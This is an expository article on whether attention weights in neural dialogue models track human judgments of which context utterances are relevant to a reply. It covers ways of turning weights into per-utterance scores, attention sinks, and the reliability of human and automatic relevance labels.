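# Whether attention weights in neural dialogue models track human judgments of relevance

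## Attention in dialogue models and the claim that it shows relevance

A dialogue model is a neural network that takes the earlier part of a conversation as input and produces the next turn. Researchers usually train such a model on recorded conversations (customer-service logs, forum threads, film subtitles), adjusting it until it gives high probability to the replies that people wrote. Each speaker's turn is an utterance. The context is the set of utterances before the reply that the model receives as input, and the post is the last of these, which the reply answers. The reply is the response, called the reference response if it comes from the data and the generated response if the model produced it. Some papers call the post the query or the message, and some call each earlier utterance "a context".

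Replies often depend on something other than the post. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *ReCoSa*, give an example from a Chinese customer-service log. A customer asks whether a trading dispute is making progress, the agent asks whether a certain order is the one in question, and the customer says yes. The agent then replies that the dispute is awaiting resolution. The post is the single word "yes", so the reply has to draw on the customer's opening question. In another exchange from the same log, the customer asks whether a product is genuine and the agent guarantees that it is. There the post is enough, and the greetings before it add nothing. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *A Static and Dynamic Attention Framework for Multi Turn Dialogue Generation*, show how earlier context can change the answer to the same question. "What do you like best there?" gets an answer about the Transformers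 after an invitation to Universal Studios and "The cold brew" after an invitation to Starbucks.

A good model should therefore use some utterances more than others. Attention is the mechanism that most designers have chosen for this.

### Attention as a weighted sum

Attention entered language processing through machine translation. The neural translation systems of the early 2010s encoded a whole source sentence as a single fixed-length vector (a list of numbers), and their quality dropped on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) kept a separate vector for every source word. For each word of the translation, their network computed how much weight to give each vector.

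The same arithmetic works with utterances in place of words. Let $h_1, \dots, h_n$ be the vectors of the $n$ utterances in the context, and let $e_j$ be a score for how well utterance $j$ fits what the model is about to produce. Then

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \exp(e_k)}, \qquad c = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j h_j .$$

The left-hand formula, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_j$, which are positive and add up to 1. The right-hand formula mixes the utterance vectors in those proportions, and the model uses the mixture $c$ to produce the next word of the response.

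Suppose a model scores the three utterances of the dispute conversation 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0. The exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 2.72, which sum to 11.76. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.63, 0.14 and 0.23. If the utterance vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the mixture would be (0.86, 0.37). The opening question contributes most to this mixture, and the agent's question contributes little.

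Weights of this kind always add up to 1, even when no utterance in the context matters to the reply, so one utterance's weight can rise only if the total weight on the others falls. Each weight is multiplied by its utterance's vector before the results are summed, so an utterance with a small weight and a long vector can contribute more than one with a large weight and a short vector.

### How dialogue models came to weight utterances

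The hierarchical recurrent encoder-decoder (HRED), the first widely used design for longer conversations, had no attention weights. Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015) adapted it from web search suggestion in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*. A recurrent network processes a sequence item by item, updating one vector at each step. HRED stacks two of these networks. The first turns the words of each utterance into an utterance vector, and the second combines those vectors, in order, into a single summary of the dialogue so far. A third recurrent network, the decoder, generates the response from that summary.

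Zhang and colleagues object that HRED treats all utterances indiscriminately. HRED assigns no explicit weight to each utterance, but some utterances can still have more influence than others, because recurrent networks tend to represent recent inputs better than distant ones. Zhang and colleagues criticize a later recurrent model for this same tendency.

*How to Make Context More Useful?* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2017) introduced explicit weights. The model sums the word vectors in each utterance, takes the cosine similarity between that sum and the same sum for the post, and applies a softmax to the similarities to get the weights. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from −1 to 1.) The weighting rule has no trainable parameters of its own, and Tian and colleagues call it "heuristic attention".

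The softmax also includes the post, whose similarity to itself is always 1. No earlier utterance can score higher than that, so none can outweigh the post. In the dispute conversation, if the two questions had similarities of 0.2 and 0.3 to the post, the weights would be 0.23 and 0.26 for the questions and 0.51 for the post, "yes". Tian and colleagues trained on samples with just one utterance before the post, where the earlier utterance can receive between 0.12 and 0.50 of the weight. Their model uses relevance to the post as a measure of relevance to the response, an assumption that fails in the dispute example. The benefit of weighting was also uneven. On BLEU-4, a score for overlap of up to four consecutive words with the reference response, the best weighted variant reached 0.69, against 0.39 for the same network without weights. A second weighted variant, which summed the weighted vectors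 instead of concatenating them as the best one did, scored below the unweighted network on BLEU-2 and BLEU-3.

*Hierarchical Recurrent Attention Network for Response Generation*, by Xing, Wu and colleagues, describes a model (HRAN) that learns its attention weights. HRAN applies attention to the words within each utterance to build the utterance's vector, and then to the utterances themselves. A small trained network scores each utterance from its vector and the decoder's current state, which reflects the reply so far, so the weights change with every word of the response. The weights need careful interpretation because HRAN's utterance-level network runs backwards, from the post to the earliest utterance. The vector at position 1 therefore carries information from everything said later as well as from the opening utterance, and the weight on that position applies to both.

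Xing and colleagues also tested HRAN with parts removed. Without the utterance-level weights, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text; lower is better) rose from 41.1 to 47.4, close to HRED's 47.5 on the same data. This is good evidence that the weights help the model predict replies. The experiment does not test whether the largest weight in a particular conversation marks the utterance that a person would pick as most relevant.

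ReCoSa, the model that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces much of the recurrent machinery with the attention of the Transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, had introduced for translation. Their motive was position bias: in their view recurrent attention leans towards nearby utterances and misses relevant ones further back. A recurrent network still encodes each utterance as a vector, to which the model attaches a code for its position. After that come three attention steps. In the first, the utterances attend to one another (self-attention) and each vector takes in information from the rest. In the second, the words of the response produced so far do the same among themselves. The third links the two: each response position supplies a query vector $q$, each utterance a key vector $k_j$, and the score is

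$$e_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and the division keeps the scores from growing with it. A softmax over these scores gives the weights. ReCoSa runs six such computations, or heads, in parallel, each with its own learned projections. One response word therefore comes with six weights for every utterance, and a ten-word response to a three-utterance context with 180 weights in all.

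A year later, in *Modeling Topical Relevance for Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2020) returned to comparing each utterance with the post instead of using a learned comparison with the response. They compared topics because, they argued, similarity between words or sentences is misleading when a conversation moves from greetings to prices to invoices.

Large language models have replaced these models and now produce most machine dialogue. They descend from the Transformer and apply attention to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Context-Driven Incremental Compression for Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation* (2026) describes the usual practice as supplying the full history again at every turn. The model processes this history as one long sequence, in which at most a few tokens mark the border between two utterances. The decoder of the original Transformer had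 six layers with eight self-attention heads each. For a history of 120 tokens, that comes to 48 × 120 = 5,760 weights for each new token, and current models have many more layers and heads. Each weight applies to a single token, so anyone who wants a weight for a whole utterance has to construct it.

Some developers now obtain a model's selection of utterances without interpreting attention weights. Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking*, trained a language model to copy the earlier utterances it needs, word for word, before it answers, so a reader can check the selection as text.

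### The claim and its three questions

Researchers have read attention weights as a sign of relevance since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a weight reflects the importance of a source word in generating the next word of the translation, and reported that the alignments "agree well with our intuition". Vaswani and colleagues mentioned that self-attention might, as a side benefit, make models more interpretable. Bilingual readers can check the alignments in a translation because they can say which English word a French word renders. A dialogue response doesn't correspond word by word to its context, and many different replies may suit the same context.

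Papers on dialogue models have also treated attention weights as a sign of relevance. Xing and colleagues averaged HRAN's weights over the words of each response, drew them as coloured bars for four conversations, and interpreted the charts as showing how the model understands a context. They had identified the important utterances in one of these conversations in their introduction, and they noted that the weights matched. Zhang and colleagues compared ReCoSa's weights with relevance labels from human annotators. They described the utterances that the model detected as "highly coherent with human's understanding", and they took this to validate the model's correctness and interpretability.

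The general claim is that a model whose attention weights agree with human judgments of relevance has identified the right utterances and bases its reply on them. This claim involves three questions.

To test whether attention weights agree with human judgments of relevance, researchers have annotators mark which utterances bear on a response, then check whether those utterances receive larger weights. The result depends on how researchers combine the many weights into one number per utterance, who or what supplied the labels, and which statistic they use to compare the weights with the labels.

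Agreement between attention weights and human rankings could come from chance or from position. Three utterances have only six possible orders, so a random ranking without ties matches a given human ranking one time in six. Position is the more serious concern, because a rule that ignores every word and ranks utterances by their closeness to the response will agree with annotators wherever they tend to mark the latest turns. Early turns raise the same problem. *PHAED*, a model that treats the two speakers separately, gave large weights to the first query of a conversation, and *A Speaker-aware Parallel Hierarchical Attentive Encoder-Decoder Model for Multi-turn Dialogue Generation* (2021) attributes this to the main topic that the first query contains. That may be right, but the query's position could also explain the large weights, and the weights alone cannot separate the two explanations.

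PHAED also gives a reason to doubt that the reply depends on the utterances with large weights. The model put little weight on the current query, which the paper attributes to a residual connection that can also carry the query's vector around the attention step to later layers. If this explanation is right, the model can rely heavily on an utterance that has a small weight.

This last question differs in kind from the other two. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which for attention weights means how well they match what people consider relevant. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what led the model to its output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment can measure only plausibility. People cannot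 judge faithfulness, because if they understood the model they would not need an explanation, and human labels reflect what people think the model should do. By this argument, even if attention weights matched human judgments perfectly, with chance and position ruled out, the third question would remain open. Researchers have disputed since 2019 how far attention weights can serve as faithful explanations.

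Attention weights can be plausible, in that they match human judgments of relevance, even when the reply does not depend on the utterance that gets most of the weight. Suppose that, in the dispute conversation, an annotator marks the opening question as relevant and two models both give it a weight of 0.63. The first model replies that the dispute is awaiting resolution, but it gives a different reply when the opening question is deleted. The second replies "Please wait", a stock phrase that suits almost any complaint, and it gives the same reply with or without the opening question.

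## From attention weights to one score per utterance

Annotators give each utterance a single label, but a model produces an attention weight for every combination of layer, head, response word and context position. Before researchers can correlate the two, they have to reduce the weights to one importance score per utterance. This takes several steps, and a different choice at any of them can change which utterance ranks first.

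### Layers and heads

The simplest option is to average over all layers and heads, which treats every head as equally informative. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which the heads are plainly not equally informative. Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, reads a report of an American football game and answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 puts large weights on the three field-goal distances, while two other heads, in layers 6 and 25, put theirs on seemingly unrelated parts of the report. In earlier tests, averaging had worked well on some language models and badly on others.

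Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn a separate coefficient for each attention head. They remove random parts of the input, record how the probability of the response changes, and fit the coefficients so that the weighted attention predicts those changes. Training took 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. The scores were reliable even for Phi-3.5-mini, where a plain average over heads did poorly. However, they no longer reflect attention alone, because the removal experiments determined how much each head counts.

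Another option is to take the largest weight from any head. *Selecting What Matters* (2026) compares four ways of scoring tokens for a different task, condensing a long text into a single vector. The maximum over all layers and heads gave the best results and the average gave the worst, perhaps because averaging smooths out signals that only a few heads carry. However, taking the maximum means that one head among hundreds can determine an utterance's score, even if that head responds only to position.

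Zhang and colleagues scored ReCoSa's six heads separately on customer-service conversations. They measured how often annotators had marked the utterance with the largest weight as relevant, which ranged from 17.3% of cases for the weakest head to 29.9% for the strongest. HRAN, an older model, reached 22.9% on the same measure, better than two of ReCoSa's heads and worse than the other four. Picking the best head after seeing the labels will overstate the agreement between attention weights and human judgments.

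### Tokens within an utterance

HRAN and ReCoSa attach weights to whole utterances, but a model that attends to tokens requires a way to combine their weights into one score per utterance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add up the weights of all the tokens in a passage. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a method for tracing an output back to the texts that caused it, starts with the mean. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) also uses a mean, over regions of an image.

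The sum and the mean can give completely different results. Suppose a context has 18 tokens in three utterances: a long greeting from the agent, a short question from the customer, and a "hello?" when no answer comes.

| Utterance | Tokens | Weight per token | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's greeting | 12 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Customer's question | 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| "Hello?" | 2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

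The greeting ranks first by sum but last by mean. With equal weights, each token would get 1/18, or 0.056. Every token of the greeting gets less than that, so the greeting has the largest sum only because it has twelve tokens.

The sum can be read clearly as the share of the mixture that comes from the utterance's positions, but it also depends on the utterance's length. If annotators mark long utterances as relevant more often, plausibly because these contain more, a summed score will agree with their judgments even when the model gives every token the same weight. A study that uses sums should therefore report how well a ranking by length alone matches the annotators' judgments.

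The mean has the opposite fault, because uninformative words dilute it. If a twelve-token utterance has a weight of 0.24 on one token and 0.01 on each of the others, its mean is 0.029, lower than that of a four-token utterance with 0.05 on every token. Wang and colleagues found that only a few tokens in a text carry weights that reflect the text's importance, so they average only the K largest weights. With K = 2, the long utterance scores 0.125 and the short one 0.05.

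They also point out that attention spreads out when several texts support the same output. If a customer asks the same question twice, the model may split its attention between the two versions, so that each ranks below a less important utterance. To correct for this, they run the model on random subsets of the texts and average each text's score over the subsets that include it. This is riskier for a conversation than for a set of search results, because removing turns can leave the rest incoherent.

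### Words of the response

Whether the weights also vary from one response word to the next depends on the model's design. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2024 comparison of static and dynamic attention, compute the scores as

$$e_i = v^{\top}\tanh(W h_i + U h_n) \quad \text{(static)}, \qquad e_{i,t} = v^{\top}\tanh(W h_i + U s_{t-1}) \quad \text{(dynamic)}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of utterance $i$, $h_n$ is the vector of the post, and $s_{t-1}$ is the decoder's state just before it produces word $t$. The model learns $v$, $W$ and $U$ in training, separately for each design. In both designs, a softmax turns the scores into weights. Static attention compares each utterance with the post once and keeps the weights fixed while the model writes the reply. Dynamic attention, as in HRAN, computes new weights for every word of the reply.

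Static weights are convenient because they need no averaging over words, but they are the same for every possible response. An annotator may mark the customer's opening question as relevant to "the dispute is awaiting resolution" and irrelevant to "thank you for confirming the order number". A static model ranks the utterances the same way for both responses, so it depends on the same assumption as Tian and colleagues' heuristic attention.

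The quality of the replies gives little reason to prefer either set of weights. On technical-support conversations from Ubuntu's Internet Relay Chat channel, Zhang and colleagues measured how similar the generated responses were to the reference responses, using averaged word vectors. The static model scored 0.6071 and the dynamic model 0.6048. They also built hybrids that use both mixtures. If a hybrid adds the static mixture $c$ to the dynamic mixture $c_t$, the weights add too:

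$$c + c_t = \sum_i (\alpha_i + \alpha_{i,t})\, h_i .$$

If it joins the two end to end instead, later parts of the network can treat them differently, so there is no single weight per utterance.

With dynamic attention, researchers usually average the weights over the words of the response. This gives "the" and "please" as much influence as the words that carry the content. Suppose a model produces the four-word reply "waiting for dispute resolution". For the word "dispute", the opening question has a weight of 0.85 and the post 0.05. For each of the other three words, the question has 0.20 and the post 0.50. The averages are 0.36 for the question and 0.39 for the post, so the post ranks first even though the question has most of the weight for "dispute", the most specific word. For long replies, Cohen-Wang and colleagues limit this problem by scoring each sentence separately. In the ReCoSa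 paper, Zhang and colleagues show the weights word by word for two conversations but do not state how they combined the weights for the rankings.

Researchers also have to decide which response to use. They can record the weights while feeding the model the reference response one word at a time, or while the model generates its own response. The labels should concern the same response as the weights. In one of the ReCoSa examples, a customer asks when a return application will be approved. The reference response is that the order has shipped and that staff will process it once it reaches the depot. ReCoSa's own reply is that the service order has not been updated and the customer should wait. The attention charts show the weights for ReCoSa's reply, but the utterances marked as relevant are those that relate to the reference response. This mismatch may not matter here because the two replies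 are similar, but it would matter for a simpler model in the same comparison, which answered "What can I do for you?"

If researchers use the reference response, the weights and the existing labels apply to the same reply, so no new annotation is needed. Researchers can also compare several models on the same words. But the weights then show how a model processes a reply it might never have given. To study the model's own replies, researchers need new annotations for each model.

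### Contexts of different lengths

An attention weight of 0.20 is an equal share in a context of five utterances and twice an equal share in a context of ten. Xing and Gulla (2022), in *Evaluating and Improving Context Attention Distribution on Multi-Turn Response Generation*, correct for this with an attention score. For a model with dynamic utterance weights, the score of utterance $k$ is

$$\mathrm{AS}_k = q \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_{k,t},$$

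where $q$ is the number of utterances in the context and $T$ the number of words in the response. Static weights need no average over $t$. A score of 100% means that the utterance receives an average share, whatever the length of the context.

The correction matters when researchers pool utterances from many conversations. An utterance with a weight of 0.25 in a four-utterance context has an attention score of 100%, and one with a weight of 0.20 in a ten-utterance context has a score of 200%. Without the correction, the first would rank above the second, and the pooled correlation would partly reflect conversation length. The correction does not affect a correlation computed within one conversation, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

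For models that attend to tokens, the paper's text describes multiplying by $m$, the number of tokens in the context, but the printed formula multiplies the summed weights by $m/q$. Neither version gives about 100% under equal weights, because an utterance of $n$ tokens would score $n$ by the text and $n/q$ by the formula. Multiplying the sum by $q$ would give 100% for an utterance of average length, and multiplying the mean by $m$ would give 100% for any utterance. In the customer-service example above, the greeting scores 144% using the sum and 72% using the mean, so correcting for context length does not settle which of the two to use.

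Xing and Gulla devised the score to compare real utterances with irrelevant ones they had inserted, but it also shows how much weight goes to the post. In ordinary Ubuntu conversations, the utterances before the post had an average score of 61.4% in the static model and 81.4% in the dynamic model. In a context of six utterances, those averages would leave the post with 49% of the total weight in the static model and 32% in the dynamic one. The static model computes its weights from the post, so Xing and Gulla attribute this result to its structure. Zhang and colleagues left the post out of their rankings for ReCoSa because one of the models they compared it with always ranked the post first.

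### Sinks and mixing in large language models

In a large language model, much of the attention goes to tokens that have nothing to do with the conversation. A head's weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is useful to it, and the surplus usually falls on the first position of the input, which often holds a beginning-of-sequence marker. Researchers call a position that collects weight regardless of its content an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites measurements by Qiu and colleagues in which the first token received an average of 46.7% of the attention across the layers of a 15-billion-parameter model, and 83% in one layer.

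Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that the first token receives almost 80% of the attention for a typical prompt in the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. They also report that 80% of this model's heads form strong sinks, which by their default criterion means giving the first token an average weight of at least 0.3. This is a different quantity, because if 80% of heads only just met that criterion, their attention to the first token would make up 24% of all the attention.

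One cause of sinks is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that every later token can attend to the first one, while the first receives no information from the others. This makes the first token a natural place for surplus weight. If it belongs to the opening utterance, that utterance will consistently score high, whatever its topic.

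Researchers can leave a separate start marker out of the calculation. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), a study of models that describe images, averages the weights over heads, sets the start marker's weight to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The order of averaging and rescaling can change which utterance ranks higher. For example, one head might give the marker 0.90 and two utterances 0.08 and 0.02, while a second head gives the marker 0.10 and the utterances 0.30 and 0.60. Averaging first and then rescaling gives the utterances 0.38 and 0.62, while rescaling each head first and then averaging gives 0.57 and 0.43. Averaging first seems better, because the other order magnifies the small weights of nearly inactive heads.

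Sinks may have functions of their own. *BOS Summary* (2026) mentions a recent analysis that found structured, global information in the sink that affects the model's output. Under a causal mask, a marker in the first position cannot contain information about later utterances, so dropping it should lose little in a study of those utterances. Sinks at later positions can contain such information, so removing them is riskier.

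Barbero and colleagues also show why a large weight on a sink may have little effect. They examined a head in the first layer of another model, Gemma 7B, that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise puts its weight on the start marker. Among the vectors that this head multiplies by its weights, the marker's was the shortest and the apostrophe's the longest. Most of the time, then, the head adds very little to the model's computation. This is a reason to scale each weight by the length of its vector:

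$$\lVert \alpha_j v_j \rVert = \alpha_j \lVert v_j \rVert .$$

Norm-based scores multiply each token's attention weight by the length of its vector. A marker with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 scores 0.08, while a word with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2 scores 0.40. This reduces the effect of attention sinks without a special rule for the first token. But the scores ignore direction, so two utterances whose vectors cancel each other out can both score high.

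Scaling does not solve the problem of mixing. After the first layer, the vector at each position already combines information from earlier positions, much as HRAN's backward network mixes later utterances into earlier ones. A weight in layer 20 on a token of the third utterance therefore applies to a vector that mixes information from that token and everything before it. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the change spread to other tokens' vectors in Gemma 7B. It spread much further when they removed the start marker, which supports their view that models use sinks to limit mixing.

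Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, is meant to trace weights back to the original tokens by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. The usual version first averages each matrix with the identity matrix to account for the part of each vector that bypasses attention. In a model with a causal mask, multiplication can shift weight toward the first token even when every layer spreads attention evenly. For example, if each of three tokens attends equally to itself and the tokens before it, the third token's weights in one layer are 0.33 for each position. Multiplying the matrices of two such layers changes these weights to 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, and multiplying three changes them to 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04.

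Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a general form of this result for a simplified model with one head per layer. As layers are added, the first token's share tends towards 1 regardless of the text's content. In real models, position codes that favour nearby tokens partly counteract this effect. Rollout scores for a dialogue still need to be compared with a ranking that puts the earliest utterance first.

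### Gradient and leave-one-out scores

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) argues that all attention-based methods, including rollout, show only how information moves inside the model, not how much a token influences the prediction. Two other kinds of score start from the prediction, and researchers can correlate either with human labels in the same way.

A gradient score measures how much a very small change in the vectors representing an utterance's tokens would change the probability of the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to each token's vector, add up the absolute values of its components, and sum over the tokens, so longer utterances tend to score higher here too.

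A leave-one-out score is the change in the model's output when one utterance is deleted, usually the drop in the log-probability of the response:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_k = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X_{-k}),$$

where $Y$ is the response, $X$ the full context and $X_{-k}$ the context without utterance $k$. It requires no choice of layer or head, but it does require one extra run of the model per utterance. It can also miss utterances that duplicate each other: if a customer gives the order number twice, deleting either mention may change almost nothing.

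## Relevance labels from people and from automatic substitutes

To evaluate an importance score, researchers compare it with a relevance label for each utterance, ideally from a person. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often generate labels with a rule, a similarity measure or another model. Errors in the labels can make the agreement between attention and relevance look weaker or stronger than it is, depending on the kind of error.

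### Labels from annotators

For the ReCoSa study, Zhang and colleagues randomly drew 500 contexts, each with its reference response, from the customer-service log. Three doctoral students in computer science labelled every utterance 1 if it was related to the response and 0 otherwise. In 98.4% of the pairs, at least one utterance was unrelated. The post was related in about 80% of cases.

Annotators may interpret "related" differently. In the dispute conversation, the agent's question about the order has the same topic as the response, but the response doesn't use it, so one annotator might mark the question as related and another might not.

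Other projects have given annotators narrower instructions. *Harnessing Evolution of Multi-Turn Conversations for Effective Answer Retrieval* (2019) concerns conversational search, in which a user asks a search system a series of questions. Three annotators selected the earlier turns that would help express what the user wanted in the current turn. Of 748 turns in 80 conversations, 71% had one such turn, 10% had two and 18% had none. The 18% probably includes the 80 opening turns, which make up 11% of the total. These labels describe relevance to the user's current turn, so they suit a static model, which computes its weights from the post, better than a dynamic one.

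When agreement on a turn fell below two-thirds, the annotators discussed it and settled on a label. Discussion probably improves the labels, but it hides how far the independent judgments differed.

Another kind of human label, used in group chats, links each message to the one it answers. *Zero-Shot Dialogue Disentanglement by Self-Supervised Entangled Response Selection* (2021) treats these reply-to links as the correct answer for attention, with a target weight of 1 on the linked message. The links suit the paper's purpose of separating interleaved conversations, but they work less well as labels of relevance because a reply may take its content from messages other than the one it answers. In the dispute conversation, the link would go to "yes", so the opening question would count as irrelevant.

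Labels also depend on how much of the conversation annotators see. *Context Does Matter* (2024) varied the number of earlier turns shown to crowd workers who were rating a system's responses. Workers who saw no earlier turns made assumptions about what the user had asked before and rated the responses as more relevant. Annotators who judge context utterances one at a time, without the turns in between, may have to make similar assumptions.

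When the weights come from a generated response but the labels were made for the reference response, a mismatch can also result from a poor reply rather than misplaced attention. Labelling the generated responses of three models for 500 contexts would give each annotator 1,500 further tasks.

### Kappa and the limit it sets

The usual measure of agreement between annotators is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

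$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed proportion of agreement, and $P_e$ is the proportion expected if annotators assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more annotators by averaging agreement over pairs of annotators.

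The kappa for the ReCoSa labels was 0.514, so the annotators' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. If they marked 20% of utterances as relevant, chance agreement would be 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and a kappa of 0.514 would mean two annotators agreed on 84% of utterances. If they marked half, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same kappa would mean they agreed on 76%. Shen, Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Select Context in a Hierarchical and Global Perspective*, followed the same procedure with 300 pairs and three postgraduate students and obtained a kappa of 0.568.

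Disagreement of this size limits the correlation that any importance score can reach. Spearman's attenuation formula gives the limit:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_{\text{score}} \, R_{\text{label}}} .$$

$R$ stands for reliability, the correlation between two independent measurements of the same thing. When two annotators mark relevance equally often, kappa for their binary labels equals the correlation between those labels, so 0.514 can serve as the reliability of one annotator's labels.

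Suppose attention weights have a true correlation of 0.60 with relevance and contain no random error. Their observed correlation with one annotator's labels, which have a reliability of 0.514, would be 0.60 × √0.514 = 0.43. Averaging the labels of three annotators would raise the labels' reliability to (3 × 0.514) / (1 + 2 × 0.514) = 0.76 and the observed correlation to 0.52. If retraining the model from a different random start also changed the weights, giving them a reliability of 0.80, the observed correlation would fall to 0.47. Even perfect importance scores would have a correlation of only 0.87 with the averaged labels.

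These numbers are approximate because the formula is exact only for ordinary correlations with independent errors, and rough for rank correlations. Kappa is also usually calculated across all conversations, and annotators may agree less about which utterances matter within a single one. Still, a moderate correlation with labels of this quality could reflect a considerably stronger relationship.

### Similarity to the response

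A pseudo label is a relevance label that comes from a rule, a similarity measure or another model instead of a person. The simplest kind is based on how similar each utterance is to the response, measured by counting shared words or by comparing vectors that represent the two texts.

Shen and colleagues used vector similarity to train their model. A pretrained sentence-embedding model (Familia for Chinese, InferSent for English) turns each utterance into a vector $x_i$ and the reference response into a vector $y$. A softmax over the scores $x_i \cdot y$ then gives each utterance a target weight.

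The dialogue model's training loss includes a penalty that grows with the distance between these targets and the model's utterance weights, averaged over the words of the response. Shen and colleagues also compared Familia's output with the majority label of their annotators and obtained a kappa of 0.863.

That number concerns Familia. The paper gives no such figure for agreement between the trained model's attention weights and people's judgments. Its evidence about the weights is a chart of one conversation, in which the third and seventh of seven utterances stand out. Familia also gave these two its highest scores, 0.160 and 0.164. Since the training penalty pushed the weights towards Familia's scores, this match mainly shows that the penalty worked. It would be circular to cite the match as evidence that a model learns to identify relevant utterances by being trained to reply.

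Familia's agreement with the majority label (0.863) is also surprisingly high compared with the annotators' agreement with each other (0.568). If relevant and irrelevant utterances are equally common and each annotator makes independent errors at the same rate, a kappa of 0.568 implies that a single annotator is wrong about 12% of the time and the majority of three about 4%. To reach 0.863 against that majority, Familia would need an error rate of only 3%, a quarter of a single annotator's.

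The agreement could also come from how the comparison was made. Familia's scores for the seven utterances add up to 1 and range only from 0.098 to 0.164, so turning them into yes-or-no labels required a cutoff, which the paper doesn't report. Choosing the cutoff after seeing the human labels would inflate the agreement. Shen and colleagues also restricted the comparison to samples that at least two annotators labelled the same. With three annotators and two possible labels, at least two always agree on any single utterance, so every utterance meets this condition. If they applied it to whole contexts instead, they kept only the contexts where two annotators agreed on every utterance, and those were probably easier to label.

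Word overlap is a cruder measure than vector similarity. *Multi-Sentence Knowledge Selection in Open-Domain Dialogue* (2022) compared two methods of choosing background facts for a dialogue model, TF-IDF, which counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, and a ranker trained on human labels. Human judges preferred the responses based on the ranker's choices, and the paper attributes this partly to TF-IDF relying heavily on shared words. A greeting that contains "hello" and "order" can share more words with a response than the question being answered does.

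### Search results and other by-products

Some pseudo labels come from testing whether an utterance is useful for another task. In *Learning to Relate to Previous Turns in Conversational Search*, Mo, Nie and colleagues (2023) first ran a search with the user's current query alone. They scored the result by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct passage comes first, 0.5 if it comes second, and so on. They then added one earlier query at a time and repeated the search. An earlier query got a positive label if it raised the score and a negative label otherwise.

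In Mo and colleagues' opening example, automatic relevance labels differ from human ones. The user's second, third and fourth queries are about Snow White, and annotators judged the second and third relevant to the fourth. The model selected the first and third as useful for the search, although the first is about the Evil Queen, a character in the same film. Mo and colleagues argue that annotators judge whether two queries are related in meaning and can't foresee how adding one will change the search results. They claim that their method selects better earlier queries than the annotators do.

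There is good reason to prefer the automatic labels for improving search, but they are less suitable for measuring plausibility because they describe what helps a particular search system. They resemble leave-one-out scores more than human judgments, except that the test adds an utterance instead of deleting one. When the current query alone already ranks a correct passage first, no earlier query can raise the score, so all earlier queries get negative labels. An improvement from rank 50 to rank 49 also counts as much as one from rank 50 to rank 1.

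Other labels come from choices people made while creating a dataset. In Wizard of Wikipedia, each response comes with one "gold" sentence of background knowledge. *Multi-Sentence Knowledge Selection in Open-Domain Dialogue* compared these gold sentences with sentences that several people had scored for relevance. In a human evaluation of 100 dialogue contexts, the sentences chosen by crowd workers led to better responses than the single gold sentence. Treating the gold sentence as the only relevant one therefore labels as irrelevant other sentences that would have served as well or better.

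The way a word is spoken can also substitute for a relevance label, because speakers tend to stress important words. *From Knowledge Augmentation to Multi-tasking* (2022) reports that, in two datasets of spoken dialogue, the attention on a word had correlations of 0.31 to 0.42 with the time the speaker took to say it, and only a slight correlation with loudness. But long words take longer to say even without emphasis, and they are more likely to carry content than words such as "the". A comparison between words of similar length would be more convincing.

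### Inserting utterances from outside the conversation

Xing and Gulla insert two foreign utterances, which they can assume are irrelevant, into the history (the utterances before the post) of a real Ubuntu conversation. They record the model's attention scores, adjusted for context length, and divide the average score of the foreign utterances by that of the original history. They then average this ratio over the test conversations. A ratio below 1 means that the foreign utterances get less attention than the original ones.

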